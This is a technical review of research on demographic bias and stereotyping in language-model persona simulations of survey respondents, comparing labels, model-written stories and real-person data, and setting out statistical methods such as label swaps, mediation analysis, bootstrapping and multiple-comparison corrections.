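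Safety training is a plausible explanation, if it teaches models to be careful when they recognise a protected group. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after it. When asked directly whether "black" goes with guilt, weapons and other negative ideas, the model agreed 49.6% of the time before safety training and 8.1% after. In an indirect test, the model had to match the words "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". An unbiased model would give "black" the negative word half the time. Llama 3 did so 64.1% of the time before safety training and 91.4% after.

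When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the two colour words, the trained version's rate fell to 38.5%. Sun and colleagues argue that the model had processed "black" as a colour, so nothing triggered more careful answers. They tested this on the smaller Llama 3 8B by inserting its internal representation of "black" and "white" as races. The rate fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, which supports the idea that recognising race reduces the bias. However, if the trained model did process "black" as a colour, some of the 91.4% may reflect the old association of darkness with evil and have little to do with people.

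### Labels against tastes and habits

In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) found that labels had a stronger effect on one measure and implied identity on another, in the same six models. The models were versions of Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, all from 2024. Some prompts named the user's group, chosen from 50. Others described something the user liked, something they often did and something they valued, in terms GPT-4o had written to suggest the group. For example, the user meant to seem white enjoyed hiking or cycling, followed darts and Formula 1, and valued individualism.

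In the first task, the models described all 50 groups to each kind of user. Neumann and colleagues measured how much the negativity of the descriptions varied with the user, and found that labels had more influence than tastes and habits. For instance, when the system prompt said the user was a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accused centrists of maintaining an unjust status quo. In the second task, the models ranked four cases, such as patients waiting for an organ, by priority. Compared with the rankings given to a user with no described identity, these rankings changed more when the prompt described the user's tastes and habits than when it used a label.

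The second measure doesn't show a larger bias between groups. It is Kendall's τ, which for a ranking without ties is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings and D the number in reverse order. Four cases make six pairs, so swapping two neighbours gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If a description of any user's hobbies made every model swap the same two patients, τ would fall for all 50 groups, yet all of them would receive the same ranking. A description also contains more text than a label, which gives the model more to react to.

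The contrast between labels and tastes was also imperfect, because the "Black" user enjoyed "Black diaspora literature and films", which comes close to stating the label.

Neumann and colleagues also found more bias when the identity was in the system prompt than in the user's message, whereas Weeber and colleagues found the reverse. The prompts' wording may explain the conflict. In *Position is Power*, the system prompt included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message contained only "I am" and the group. Weeber and colleagues' system prompts had no such instruction. Neumann and colleagues may therefore have measured the effect of telling a model to use an identity as well as the effect of where the identity appeared.

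### Why the studies disagree about labels

The model's role probably explains more of the disagreement than the metric does. In *ImplicitBBQ*, the model judges two strangers and can always answer "unknown". A stereotyped answer would insult one of them, and naming their groups makes that risk obvious. When a user writes "I am 60" before asking about salary, the age looks relevant and the model has to give a number. A model told to play a Hispanic woman has been instructed to use the label. Labels could therefore make a model more careful when it judges others and less careful when it serves a user or plays a persona. This remains a hypothesis because none of these studies tested the same cues in all three roles.

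The strength of the cue also matters. "Implicit" describes both a past conversation, from which models almost never identified a Black user, and a statement such as "Person A prays namaz", which is close to a definition of being Muslim. *ImplicitBBQ* selected cues that people would recognise. In one example it gives, Llama 3.1 8B refused to write a joke linking terrorism with Muslims, or with someone called Mohammed, but wrote one about a person who prays five times a day. The most biased answers may come from cues that are clear enough to convey the group but don't resemble the words that safety training covers.

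Background stories contain many cues of this kind. A story may mention that a persona attends a mosque or cooks her grandmother's kimchi without stating her religion or race. Removing the labels would not remove the identity, and the results of *ImplicitBBQ* suggest that it could make the answers more stereotyped. However, that benchmark had models judge strangers, and when Lutz and colleagues tested cues on models playing a person, they did not include habits or tastes.

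## The view that personas need more detail from real people

The fifth explanation is that outputs are skewed because the persona gives the model too little information. "A 45-year-old woman from Ohio" describes tens of thousands of people who disagree about most things. A model given only those labels can only give the answer it associates with them, so it will tend to give the same answer for all of these women. On this view, the model would depend less on the stereotype if it had a woman's own account of her life or her answers to other questions.

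A story that a model writes from three labels, however long, contains no more information about the real woman than the labels do. The view is therefore compatible with the election experiments, in which longer model-written personas pushed the vote towards the Democrats. If the view is right, real detail will make simulated people more accurate and less stereotyped, but invented detail will not.

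### Adding real detail in stages

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested this prediction with SCOPE, a set of profiles they built by asking 124 Americans 141 questions each. They used some of the answers to build personas: demographics (13 questions), social behaviour such as media use and voting (37), personality (30) and life stories (10). They kept others for testing, including those on values and daily habits. Because each persona corresponded to one participant, they could add or remove parts of the profile and compare the model's answers with that person's own.

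They ran seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was among the best performers. The correlation is between each person's answers and the model's across 72 questions, averaged over all participants. Accuracy is the share of answers that match exactly. A value of zero in the last column would match real people.

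| Persona | Correlation | Accuracy | Over-accentuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.448 | 20.5% | – |
| Labels only | 0.624 | 35.1% | +101.2% |
| Labels and life stories | 0.642 | 37.7% | −8.3% |
| Labels and personality | 0.656 | 38.6% | +75.5% |
| Full profile | 0.667 | 39.7% | −6.4% |
| Model's summary of the full profile | 0.649 | 38.1% | −38.4% |
| Partial profile completed by a model | 0.608 | 43.4% | −40.4% |
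| Life stories and personality, no labels | 0.658 | 39.7% | −56.4% |

Demographic labels raised accuracy by 14.6 percentage points over no persona, and the remaining details from real people's profiles added only 4.6 more. The correlations overstate how well every version performs. GPT-4o reached a correlation of 0.448 with no information about the person, probably because most people rate the same statements higher, so a model that has learned the usual pattern will correlate with almost anyone.

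Two rows don't fit the simple view that facts from real people work better. The most accurate persona was one whose missing parts a model had guessed, although it also had the lowest correlation of any persona. Adding the labels and social behaviour to the life stories and personality scores did not improve GPT-4o's accuracy.

The 72 test questions appear to include the 37 on social behaviour that are also in the full profile. If the model had seen the answers to those 37, it should have got nearly all of them right. It got 44.4% right with the full profile and 40.8% with only labels, so leaked answers probably don't explain the improvement.

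In a second test, GPT-4o answered 441 questions from SimBench, a collection of large social surveys. It chose the most common answer in the matching demographic group 58.4% of the time with the full profile, 51.8% with labels only, and 49.6% with Nemotron's model-written personas. But a simulation could score 100% on this measure even if every member of a group gave the same answer, so the test can't show whether real detail restores the differences between individuals.

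### What the 1.5% figure measures

The over-accentuation scores depend on comparing pairs of people. For each of the 7,626 possible pairs of participants, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues calculated how similar the two people's demographics were (d) and how similar their answers to 134 questions were (s). They then correlated the two measures across all pairs:

r = corr(d, s).

For the real participants, r was 0.132, so demographic similarity explained about 1.7% of the variance in how similar two people's answers were (r² = 0.017). The paper's figure is roughly 1.5%.

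The 1.5% is a share of the variance in agreement between people, not of the variance in the answers themselves. If two groups are the same size, and 75% of one and 25% of the other answer yes to a question, group membership explains 25% of the variance in the answers. Two people from the same group would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), and two people from different groups would agree 37.5% of the time. The correlation between sharing a group and agreeing would be 0.25, so sharing a group would explain only 6.25% of the variance in agreement.

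The SCOPE figure also combines 13 attributes, most of which were only weakly related to the answers. Similarity in answers had a correlation of 0.110 with similarity in race and 0.090 with similarity in political orientation, but close to zero with similarity in age or education. The 1.5% may therefore greatly understate how well a label such as political orientation predicts some answers.

To score a model, the team replaced the human answers with the model's and calculated

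over-accentuation = 100 × (r_model − r_human) / r_human.

With labels only, GPT-4o scored +101.2%, which means its correlation (r) was about 0.27, twice the human value. The share of variance explained was about 7%, roughly four times the human share. With the full profile, the correlation was close to the human one.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues describe the personas without labels as having much lower bias. But by their formula, −56.4% is further from real people than −6.4%. Those personas made demographically similar people less alike than they really are, which is also an error in a simulated survey.

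Personality scores improved accuracy slightly more than life stories did, but they left most of the over-accentuation, which life stories almost eliminated. The effect also varied by race. Among the real Asian participants, demographic similarity had no relationship with similarity in answers (r = −0.004). The correlation was 0.216 for their labels-only personas and 0.095 for their full profiles. These figures are rough because there were only 18 Asian participants.

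### Interviews with a thousand people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger test. Its latest version uses a current model, Claude Opus 5.5. In 2024, each of 1,052 US adults spent about two hours talking to an AI voice interviewer about their lives and views on society. They then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, which showed how consistently people answer the same questions.

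Opus 5.5 answered as each participant from five kinds of persona:

| Persona | GSS accuracy | Personality correlation | Error in games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Short paragraph by the participant | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| *The participants, two weeks later* | *79.5%* | *0.95* | *0.21* |

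Always choosing the sample's most common answer to each GSS question would have been right 59.3% of the time. Labels therefore gave Opus 5.5 almost no information about how an individual differed from everyone else. The interview and survey answers together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the model's accuracy with labels and the participants' own consistency.

Park and colleagues withheld the answer to each question they tested and removed 27 GSS questions that overlapped with the interview. Even so, participants directly stated the answers to about one in ten scored questions during their interviews and gave a basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Some of the gain therefore came from looking up or deducing facts, such as that a full-time student probably has no boss.

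The richer profiles also reduced stereotyping. The researchers checked whether each persona's answers agreed more with the actual person or with a prediction from age, gender, race, ideology and party. Answers based on the participants' short paragraphs were 15.6 percentage points closer to the demographic prediction than to the person, while those based on the combined profiles were 3.6 points closer to the person. The combined profiles also made political differences more realistic. The average correlation between an attitude and a person's ideology was 0.57 with labels, 0.38 with the combined profiles and 0.26 among the participants, so the combined profiles removed about 60% of the excess correlation.

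Park and colleagues also compared how accurately the model predicted different groups. They call the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups a demographic parity difference, but it measures differences in accuracy, not in how often each group chose an action. For political ideology, the gap in GSS accuracy fell from 7.9 points with labels to 5.2 with the combined profile. The groups also differed by 5.2 points in how consistent their own answers were over two weeks, so a simulation could hardly be expected to do better. For education, the gap fell from 6.9 to 2.7 points.

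Not every gap narrowed. Interviews alone widened the racial gap by 1.8 points, and the gap by religious attendance rose from 2.7 to 3.9 with the combined profile. Gender gaps were tiny with every kind of persona.

In the economic games, more detailed profiles did not make the predictions more accurate. The errors for the five kinds of persona ranged from 0.27 to 0.29, about the same as the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. Opus 5.5 stayed too close to the choices that earn the most money, however detailed the player's profile was. What people say about their lives seems to predict their survey answers better than it predicts what they do with money.

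Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops such simulations, although they collected the data before founding it. Several of the results, such as the failure in the games, would be unwelcome to someone selling these simulations.

### The claim that detail is enough

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* goes further and argues that sufficiently detailed and realistic profiles are all a simulation needs. Its main experiment had DeepSeek V3 take a 120-item personality test as four sets of 600 personas. For each of five traits, the researchers measured the distance between the simulated and human averages across age groups, then combined the five distances:

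D = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄² + d₅²).

| Personas | Distance from human norms |
|---|---|
| Model-written, based on census records | 70.25 |
| The same, with an instruction not to seem idealised | 63.45 |
| Model-written in the style of a novelist, at least 2,000 words | 51.21 |
| Characters created by human authors of fiction | 23.75 |

The distances fall steadily, but the steps do not isolate the effect of detail. The second step changed the test instructions but not the profiles. The last step, which brought the largest improvement, replaced the author as well as the profiles. The characters were also not real people, and DeepSeek V3 may have been trained on text about many of them.

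The third step is the best evidence for the claim, because a model wrote the profiles both before and after it. It also counts against the idea that model-written detail always adds skew. The first set of personas was too agreeable and conscientious and not anxious enough. A novelist's characters need fears and conflicts, so the new instructions probably made the generator's inventions less flattering. The distance from the human norm fell from 26.50 to 9.98 for neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety and low mood, but rose from 24.39 to 30.80 for extraversion.

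A model can match human averages by age without giving each person the right personality or representing women and men accurately. In a smaller experiment, DeepSeek V3 took the test 300 times with each of five profiles. Removing detail from the profiles made the scores less stable and the personas harder to tell apart. This does not show that the detailed personas were accurate either, because a stereotyped character can also be stable and easy to recognise.

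The conflict with the election experiments is therefore smaller than it first appears. Those experiments compared votes and opinions, where the generator's cheerful, liberal-leaning details did harm. The personality experiment measured traits, where a change in writing style could correct the same cheerfulness. This difference in what the experiments measured explains part of the disagreement, and the rest may come from who supplied the details or which details they supplied.

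### Who supplies the facts

In Park and colleagues' study, GSS accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7% when a model turned the interviews into bullet points. Randomly removing 80% of each transcript reduced it to 67.1%, still far above the 60.4% for demographic labels. A model can therefore write the profile with little loss of accuracy if the facts come from the person, and the profile doesn't need to be very long.

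The paragraphs that participants wrote about themselves did no better on the GSS than demographic labels, presumably because they contained little that was relevant to the questions.

Social media posts are a cheaper source of facts than interviews. In *SYNTHIA*, Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 27B write life stories based on the posts of about 3,000 Bluesky users. For comparison, the same model also wrote stories without any posts. Other models then answered questions from two Pew surveys as these personas. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between their answers and those of the real respondents, so lower is better.

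| Source of the persona | 2018 survey | 2021 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's stories based on posts | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Gemma's stories without posts | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Personas written by people for an older dialogue dataset | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Human reference | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Real posts made a large difference on one survey and a negligible one on the other. The human-written personas were the least accurate on the 2021 survey, which again suggests that human authorship doesn't guarantee accuracy. Every set of personas was much further from the survey results than the human reference was.

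The stories based on posts still contained a good deal of invention. Rahimzadeh and colleagues split a sample of them into separate claims and checked each against the user's posts. The posts supported 58% of the claims when Gemma had fewer than 20 posts and 75% when it had more than 200, so a quarter of a profile based on real data can still be guesswork.

The new stories had a smaller gap between the best- and worst-simulated gender groups than an earlier set invented by Llama 3 70B (0.17 versus 0.22), and smaller gaps in four of the five demographic categories. Part of that improvement may come from using a different model to write the stories. The study also had no labels-only personas, so it can't show whether the posts helped more than simply stating each user's age and sex.

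### Which facts help

Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, compared personas based on real people's data with prompts containing a single label, such as the person's sex. The single label usually produced answers closer to those of real groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read people's film reviews, shopping histories or survey answers, wrote a persona for each person and later answered a different survey as those personas. On the GSS, the total variation distance from real groups' answers was 0.151 with the single label, 0.163 with shopping histories and 0.169 with film reviews.

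One reason is that a person's taste in films is a weak predictor of their answers to most GSS questions. Another is that Claude had to guess each person's demographics from the data, so some women's personas ended up in the simulated group of men. When Lee and colleagues sorted the personas by true demographics instead, accuracy improved, and in several cases the personas were then more accurate than the single label.

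Facts closely related to the questions worked better. In another test, the team built personas from part of each respondent's GSS answers and used them to predict the rest. The distance was smaller when the persona included 80% of the questions and the respondent's true demographics than when it had one label. This held in all three random splits of the questions (0.111 against 0.131, 0.139 against 0.147, and 0.153 against 0.169), and the gain was largest for small demographic groups. This fits Gui and Toubia's pricing study, in which one fact about spending habits helped greatly, but adding less relevant facts increased the errors again.

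If relevance matters this much, well-chosen traits might help even if they don't come from a real person. *MetaPersona* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this using more than 11,000 published studies of human behaviour. For each task, the system finds relevant studies, picks three traits that those studies link to the outcome, and gives each persona values that are plausible for its demographics. When the task was judging news headlines, one trait was the habit of thinking a problem through before answering. The values are only partly empirical, because a model estimated how the traits are distributed, and also how strongly they are related when a paper's abstract gave no figure.

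The table shows the average error for GPT-5.2. Each task has its own scale, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Persona | Telling real headlines from fake | Support for reducing income differences | Attitudes to AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.257 | 0.812 | 0.248 |
| Model-written life story | 0.304 | 0.828 | 0.250 |
| Traits guessed by the model | 0.268 | 0.842 | 0.252 |
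| Traits chosen from the literature | 0.216 | 0.832 | 0.217 |

On headlines and AI tools, the literature-based traits also had the lowest errors with Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On income differences, they had the lowest errors with those two models but not with GPT-5.2. With labels only, GPT-5.2 greatly overestimated how well people spot fake news headlines, and Ye and colleagues' traits roughly halved that overestimate. Part of this improvement is a general correction, because a persona that doesn't always think carefully will make more of the mistakes real people make, even if the model has given that trait to the wrong person.

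Whether a detail is relevant to the question therefore seems to explain more of these results than whether it came from a real person. Real interviews and survey answers helped on related questions, real film reviews did not, and relevant traits sometimes helped even though no individual had supplied them. Relevant details can also do harm when a model invents them. For example, generators wrote a persona's attitude to authority and in effect decided whether that person would attend a protest. The source of a fact matters most when the fact comes close to answering the question. None of these experiments varied source and relevance separately while keeping the amount of detail the same, so this remains an interpretation.

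### A test against Korean surveys

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested both detailed invented personas and sparse real ones in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They first took 640 Korean personas from a Nemotron collection, each with census-based attributes and a synthetic life story. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol answered eight policy questions as each persona, choosing between two positions each time, and the team compared its answers with two national surveys of about 3,000 people each.

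| What the prompt contained | Average gap from the survey |
|---|---|
| No persona | 41 points |
| "You are a South Korean citizen" | 39 points |
| Sex, age, education and region | 30 points |
| The full persona with its story | 31 points |

The stories added nothing to the labels. With the full persona, GPT-6-sol also did no better than guessing at the differences between groups. In 110 comparisons between two groups, it matched the direction of the real difference 49 times, reversed it 51 times and showed no difference ten times. For example, real Koreans aged 60 and over were slightly more likely than those under 30 to prefer stronger environmental penalties to voluntary efforts (53% against 49%), but the older personas were less likely than the younger ones to prefer them (32% against 39%).

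Some real differences were so small that the surveys may show the wrong direction. That can't explain the whole result, because GPT-6-sol did no better on the 39 differences larger than five points, matching the direction of 14 and reversing 19. Jang and colleagues also tested GPT-6-luna, GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek-V4.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash, and none matched more than 51 of the 110 directions.

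The personas were also too uniform. On three environmental questions in their original form, respondents picked a first and second choice from a longer list. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region made the same two choices 4% to 8% of the time, while two GPT-6-sol personas did so 46% to 47% of the time.

These results support the claim that invented stories can't replace information about real people, but they don't show whether real information would have helped. The second part of the study comes closer to testing that. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens debated whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Jang and colleagues simulated the panel using survey records of 498 real respondents, sampled to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. Before any discussion, 57% of the panel members who took a side wanted construction to resume. Across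 the six models, the simulated share ranged from 29% to 89%.

The models usually identified which of two groups was more supportive when the real difference exceeded five points, but their estimates for each group were wrong by 10 to 32 points on average. After the real debate, 59.2% of the panel favoured resuming construction, but in all six models most of the simulated citizens ended up against it. The simulated citizens moved to similar positions even when they could not see one another's arguments, so the discussion explained little of the change.

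This apparent failure involved personas built from real people, but each record gave only a person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, so the models had no more information about these respondents than about any labels-only persona. Jang and colleagues then added one relevant fact to each persona, the side the respondent had taken in the first survey. The final shares moved closer to the panel's, mostly because the models kept to the side they had been given.

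## How to test whether the label or the story causes the skew

Most of the studies described so far changed the label and the story together. A persona labelled "very conservative" also had a biography that a model wrote to fit that label, so the label or the biography could have caused a gap between groups. To separate the two, researchers can remove parts of the persona, swap the label while keeping the story, test different pairings of generator and simulator models, ask the model which facts it assumed, or have readers guess the group from a story without its label.

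### Removing parts of the persona

The simplest test is to ask the same question with the full persona, the label alone, the story alone and neither, and to compare the gap between groups each time. If a gap appears with only the label or only the story, that element is enough to cause one. Both can be enough, because the story may repeat what the label already conveys. In the flood study, Li, Shirado and Das found that GPT-4o showed gaps by gender and race only when the story covered evacuation.

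Removing parts of a persona can also show how much each part adds to accuracy. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) describes a test of this on about 2,000 people, with GPT-4.1 mini as the simulator. A model can score well by giving everyone the typical answer, so the analysis first subtracted each question's average. It then measured the share of the remaining human variation that the simulated answers explained. Adding demographics to an empty persona raised that share by about 2 percentage points. A summary of the person added less than 1 point, and the full profile added about 2 more.

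If a researcher deletes a fact from a persona, such as its political party, the simulator may assume a replacement, as Gui and Toubia's argument implies. The parts of a persona can also interact. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, removing the demographics from Qwen3 32B's personas made the simulation less accurate, but removing the personality traits as well made it more accurate. A researcher who had tried only one of these deletions would have misjudged the effect of the other.

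Another way to use removal is to compare the answers from different versions of the persona. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the answers of twins with full personas differed by 0.132 from those of twins with only demographics, by 0.175 from those of twins with no persona, and by 0.252 from those of the real people. The paper treats this as evidence that the twins rely too much on demographics. The comparison with real people is weak support, because two sets of answers from one model share that model's tendencies. The comparison with no-persona twins is better support, because their answers share the same tendencies but were still further from the full-persona answers than the demographics-only answers were.

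### Swapping the label and keeping the story

A swap keeps all the text and changes only the label. The researcher has a generator write many stories for group A and many for group B, then deletes names, pronouns and direct statements of the group. The simulator answers as each story's character twice, once with each label. Suppose these shares of the personas choose some action (the numbers are invented):

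| | Stories written for A | Stories written for B |
|---|---|---|
| Label A | 70% | 45% |
| Label B | 66% | 40% |

An ordinary simulation would produce only the 70% and the 40%, a gap of 30 percentage points. The other two cells let us separate the label's effect from the stories' effect. Changing the label from B to A adds 4 points with the A stories and 5 points with the B stories, an average of 4.5. Changing the stories from B to A adds 25 points under label A and 26 under label B, an average of 25.5, and the two averages add up to the 30-point gap.

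The averages are a fair summary here because the label has nearly the same effect with either set of stories. They would mislead if the four cells were 70%, 40%, 40% and 40%. The label and the story would then each have an average effect of 15 points, although neither has any effect unless the other matches it. A study should therefore publish all four cells.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

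In the example, the label causes the whole 30-point gap in the finished simulation, because the generator produced the A stories in response to label A. The label causes 4.5 of those points directly and the rest through the stories.

Statisticians call this mediation, and the story is the mediator. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), a review, sets out the standard definitions, which it traces to Pearl's work of 2001. Let Y(a, s) be the share choosing the action when the simulator sees label a and a story written for group s. Then

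total effect = Y(A, A) − Y(B, B) = 70 − 40 = 30
direct effect = Y(A, B) − Y(B, B) = 45 − 40 = 5
indirect effect = Y(A, A) − Y(A, B) = 70 − 45 = 25.

The indirect effect is the part of the label's effect that passes through the story, and the direct effect is the rest. Starting from group A instead gives a direct effect of 4 and an indirect effect of 26, and averaging the two versions again gives 4.5 and 25.5.

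The route matters for reducing the gap, because hiding the label from the simulator but keeping the stories would remove only 4 or 5 points, while hiding it from the generator would remove about 25. If a researcher only wants to know whether the whole system treats the groups differently, the total effect is the right figure.

All of these are effects of editing a prompt. *ACE-Align* (2026), which trains models to match the response shifts found in surveys, warns against reading them as effects of a demographic attribute on real people, because such attributes aren't randomly assigned.

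The direct effect also depends on how much other text surrounds the label. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) therefore defines two effects for an attribute: one when it appears alone, and one averaged over combinations with other attributes. The difference can be enormous. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, changed one attribute at a time in short prompts and measured the shift in log odds,

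z = log P(A) − log P(B),

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities the model gives to two answers. They then put the same statements into full profiles. In open base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had no further training to follow instructions, only 2% to 10% of the effect remained. At 10%, an attribute that moves a choice from 50% to 70% by itself would move it only to about 52%. The cause may be the length of the profile or the position of the statement, and some of the effects were so small that rounding inside the model could distort them.

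### Leaks and unlikely people

Even without names and pronouns, a detail such as a grandmother's kimchi can reveal the group. The simulator may then apply its own stereotype of that group, whatever the label. The 25.5 points in the example could therefore come from both the simulator's associations with the group and the generator's choice of details.

Swaps also create personas to which a model assigns low probability, such as one with a conservative label and a story written for a liberal. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) gives the example of a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal because they care more about a stable power grid. Such people exist, but models portray them less reliably. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024), Liu, Diab and Fried found that older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo,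 were 9.7% less steerable towards unlikely personas than towards likely ones. The difference was largest for political personas.

How unlikely personas affect a 2×2 test depends on how the model reacts to them. If it chooses the action 6 percentage points less often in both swapped cells, the two errors cancel, and the average effects stay at 4.5 points for the label and 25.5 for the story. But Liu, Diab and Fried suspect that models overgeneralise from the demographic description when the persona is unlikely. Answers in the swapped cells would then move towards the label's stereotype. If 45% became 51% and 66% became 60%, the label's effect would rise to 10.5 points and the story's would fall to 19.5.

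One solution is to use stories that could plausibly belong to either group. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) describes a way to find them. A model first looks for an explicit statement such as "I am a proud Democrat". If there is none, it estimates how probable each group is, given the story. *Anamnesis* (2026), an open-source platform, offers a database of life stories that a model has labelled by answering demographic questions about them. A researcher could pick stories with nearly even odds of belonging to either group and attach either label. The drawback is that this selection excludes the most stereotyped stories, which probably contribute most to the skew in ordinary simulations.

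### Crossing generator and simulator models

A swap can't show whether a story affects the answer through what the generator wrote or through how the simulator interprets it. To find out, researchers have several generators write stories from the same labels and have several simulators answer as every persona. Changing only the generator shows whether the content of the stories affects the gap, and changing only the simulator shows whether interpretation does. Li, Chen and colleagues also ran each simulator on census labels alone as a baseline without any generator. Li and Yao later ran one version of this test and found that GPT-4.1's simulated vote shifted when its personas included details that Llama had added.

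Using several simulators also shows how much the size of a gap depends on the model. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) crossed four demographic factors with several models, including GLM-4.7, in simulations of mental health patients. The demographic factors explained 70.3% of the variance in the average scores. Differences in how strongly each model responded to those factors explained about 23%, while combinations of demographics explained only 1.3%. The same groups tended to score higher in every model, but the size of the gaps varied. A study with a single simulator could therefore badly misjudge the size of a gap even if it finds the right direction.

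Agreement between models is harder to interpret. Two models trained on much the same text may have the same stereotype, so a gap that appears in every combination could come from either step. Adding stories written by people and withholding the label from the simulator would each help.

### Assumed facts and readers' guesses

When the prompt contains no story, the researcher can use questions to test what details the model fills in about the persona. The pricing study's fill-in-the-blank prompts do this one fact at a time. The researcher should put these questions to a separate copy of the persona, because asking about income just before a decision may increase its effect on that decision.

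The reported facts only suggest what might explain a gap, because the model may not have used them in its decision. The researcher therefore needs to repeat the original question with the same income, religion and party stated for both groups. If the gap shrinks, the assumed facts probably contributed to it. If it doesn't, either those facts had little effect or the model assumed some other fact that the researcher didn't ask about.

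Stories need a different check, in which people or a separate model read each story without its label and guess the group. With two equally common groups, random guessing is right 50% of the time, so 90% accuracy would mean the stories reveal the label almost completely. In the atlas, Alexander and colleagues had researchers guess the trait from the scenarios but not from the personas, so their screening doesn't show how much the personas revealed.

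A correct guess shows that the story contains the information, but not that the simulator used it. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports a similar distinction inside one language model, where the clearest sign that identity affected answers came from the type of attribute the model represented least faithfully. Readers can also miss cues that a model detects. Recording the guesses and comparing the gap in easily recognised stories with the gap in ambiguous ones is therefore better than discarding every story that someone guessed correctly.

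### Gaps that arise by chance

None of these procedures is useful if the gap is random. Suppose six groups of 20 personas each have a true rate of 50%, so there is no real difference between them. Let F(x) be the probability that at most x of a group's 20 personas choose the action. A boundary between x and x + 1 separates the lowest group from the highest unless all six groups are at or below x, which has probability F(x)⁶, or all six are above it, which has probability (1 − F(x))⁶. The gap, counted in personas, is the number of boundaries that separate the two groups. Its expected value is therefore

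Σ [1 − F(x)⁶ − (1 − F(x))⁶] = 5.62,

where the sum runs from x = 0 to x = 19. Dividing by 20 gives 0.28, or 28 percentage points.

A normal approximation gives almost the same answer. With 20 personas per group, the standard deviation of one group's rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.112. The highest and lowest of six draws from a normal distribution are 2.53 standard deviations apart on average, so the expected gap is 0.112 × 2.53 = 0.28, or 28 points. With 100 personas per group, it falls to about 13 points.

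Li, Shirado and Das used a parametric bootstrap to allow for this, as did the atlas team. The method simulates random answers for each group at one shared rate, usually the average across groups, records the gap, and repeats the process thousands of times. The observed gap counts as significant if it is larger than 95% of the simulated ones. In the example with six groups, chance would produce a gap of at least 45 points about 7% of the time and one of at least 50 points about 3% of the time, so of the two, only a 50-point gap would be significant.

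This method treats each persona as an independent draw, but 20 stories that one generator wrote from one prompt may be so alike that they contain much less information than 20 independent ones. Fifty answers from one persona to the same question also shouldn't be counted as answers from 50 different people, so a safer bootstrap resamples whole personas with all their answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* resampled its participants this way 1,000 times.

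Searching repeatedly for gaps can also produce false positives. If none of the atlas's 804 pairings of activity and trait had a real gap, testing each one with up to three retries could still produce up to about 149 significant results. The team kept 506 cases, so most are probably real, but the p-values can't show which ones are false. The published gaps are probably also too large on average, because the search was more likely to keep runs in which chance widened the gap. The best remedy is to repeat each case with newly written personas, which the atlas's reruns on other models did not do.

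Studies that make many comparisons also need a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. It ranks m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p(k) ≤ 0.05 × k / m.

At a 0.05 level, the Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the kth smallest of m p-values with 0.05k/m. It finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below that threshold, and counts the k smallest p-values as significant. If five tests give 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.300, Benjamini–Hochberg keeps three results, because 0.021 is below its threshold of 0.03, while 0.045 and 0.300 are above theirs of 0.04 and 0.05. Bonferroni uses a threshold of 0.01 for all five tests and keeps only one.

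Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a study's conclusion. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) tested whether simulated personalities in 11 models changed differently after life events depending on gender, and no gender comparison survived the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The search in *Readable, Faithful, Used* covered every layer of the model for six types of attribute, and after correction the strongest effect had a p-value of 0.066, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

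### Random strings in place of groups

A bootstrap accounts for random variation between answers, but a model's answers can also change merely because a few characters in the prompt differ. Yin and Huang (2025) designed a check for this in *DIF*. They gave eight open models from 2024 the same 1,000 multiple-choice school maths problems. The baseline prompt told the model that it was "a helpful American assistant" and should closely embody that identity. Each of the other prompts added one of 21 groups, as in "a helpful Asian American assistant". The models always chose the most likely next word, so repeating a prompt would give the same answers.

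If s₀ is the number of correct answers with the baseline prompt and sᵢ the number with group i, then

bias = average of |s₀ − sᵢ| / s₀
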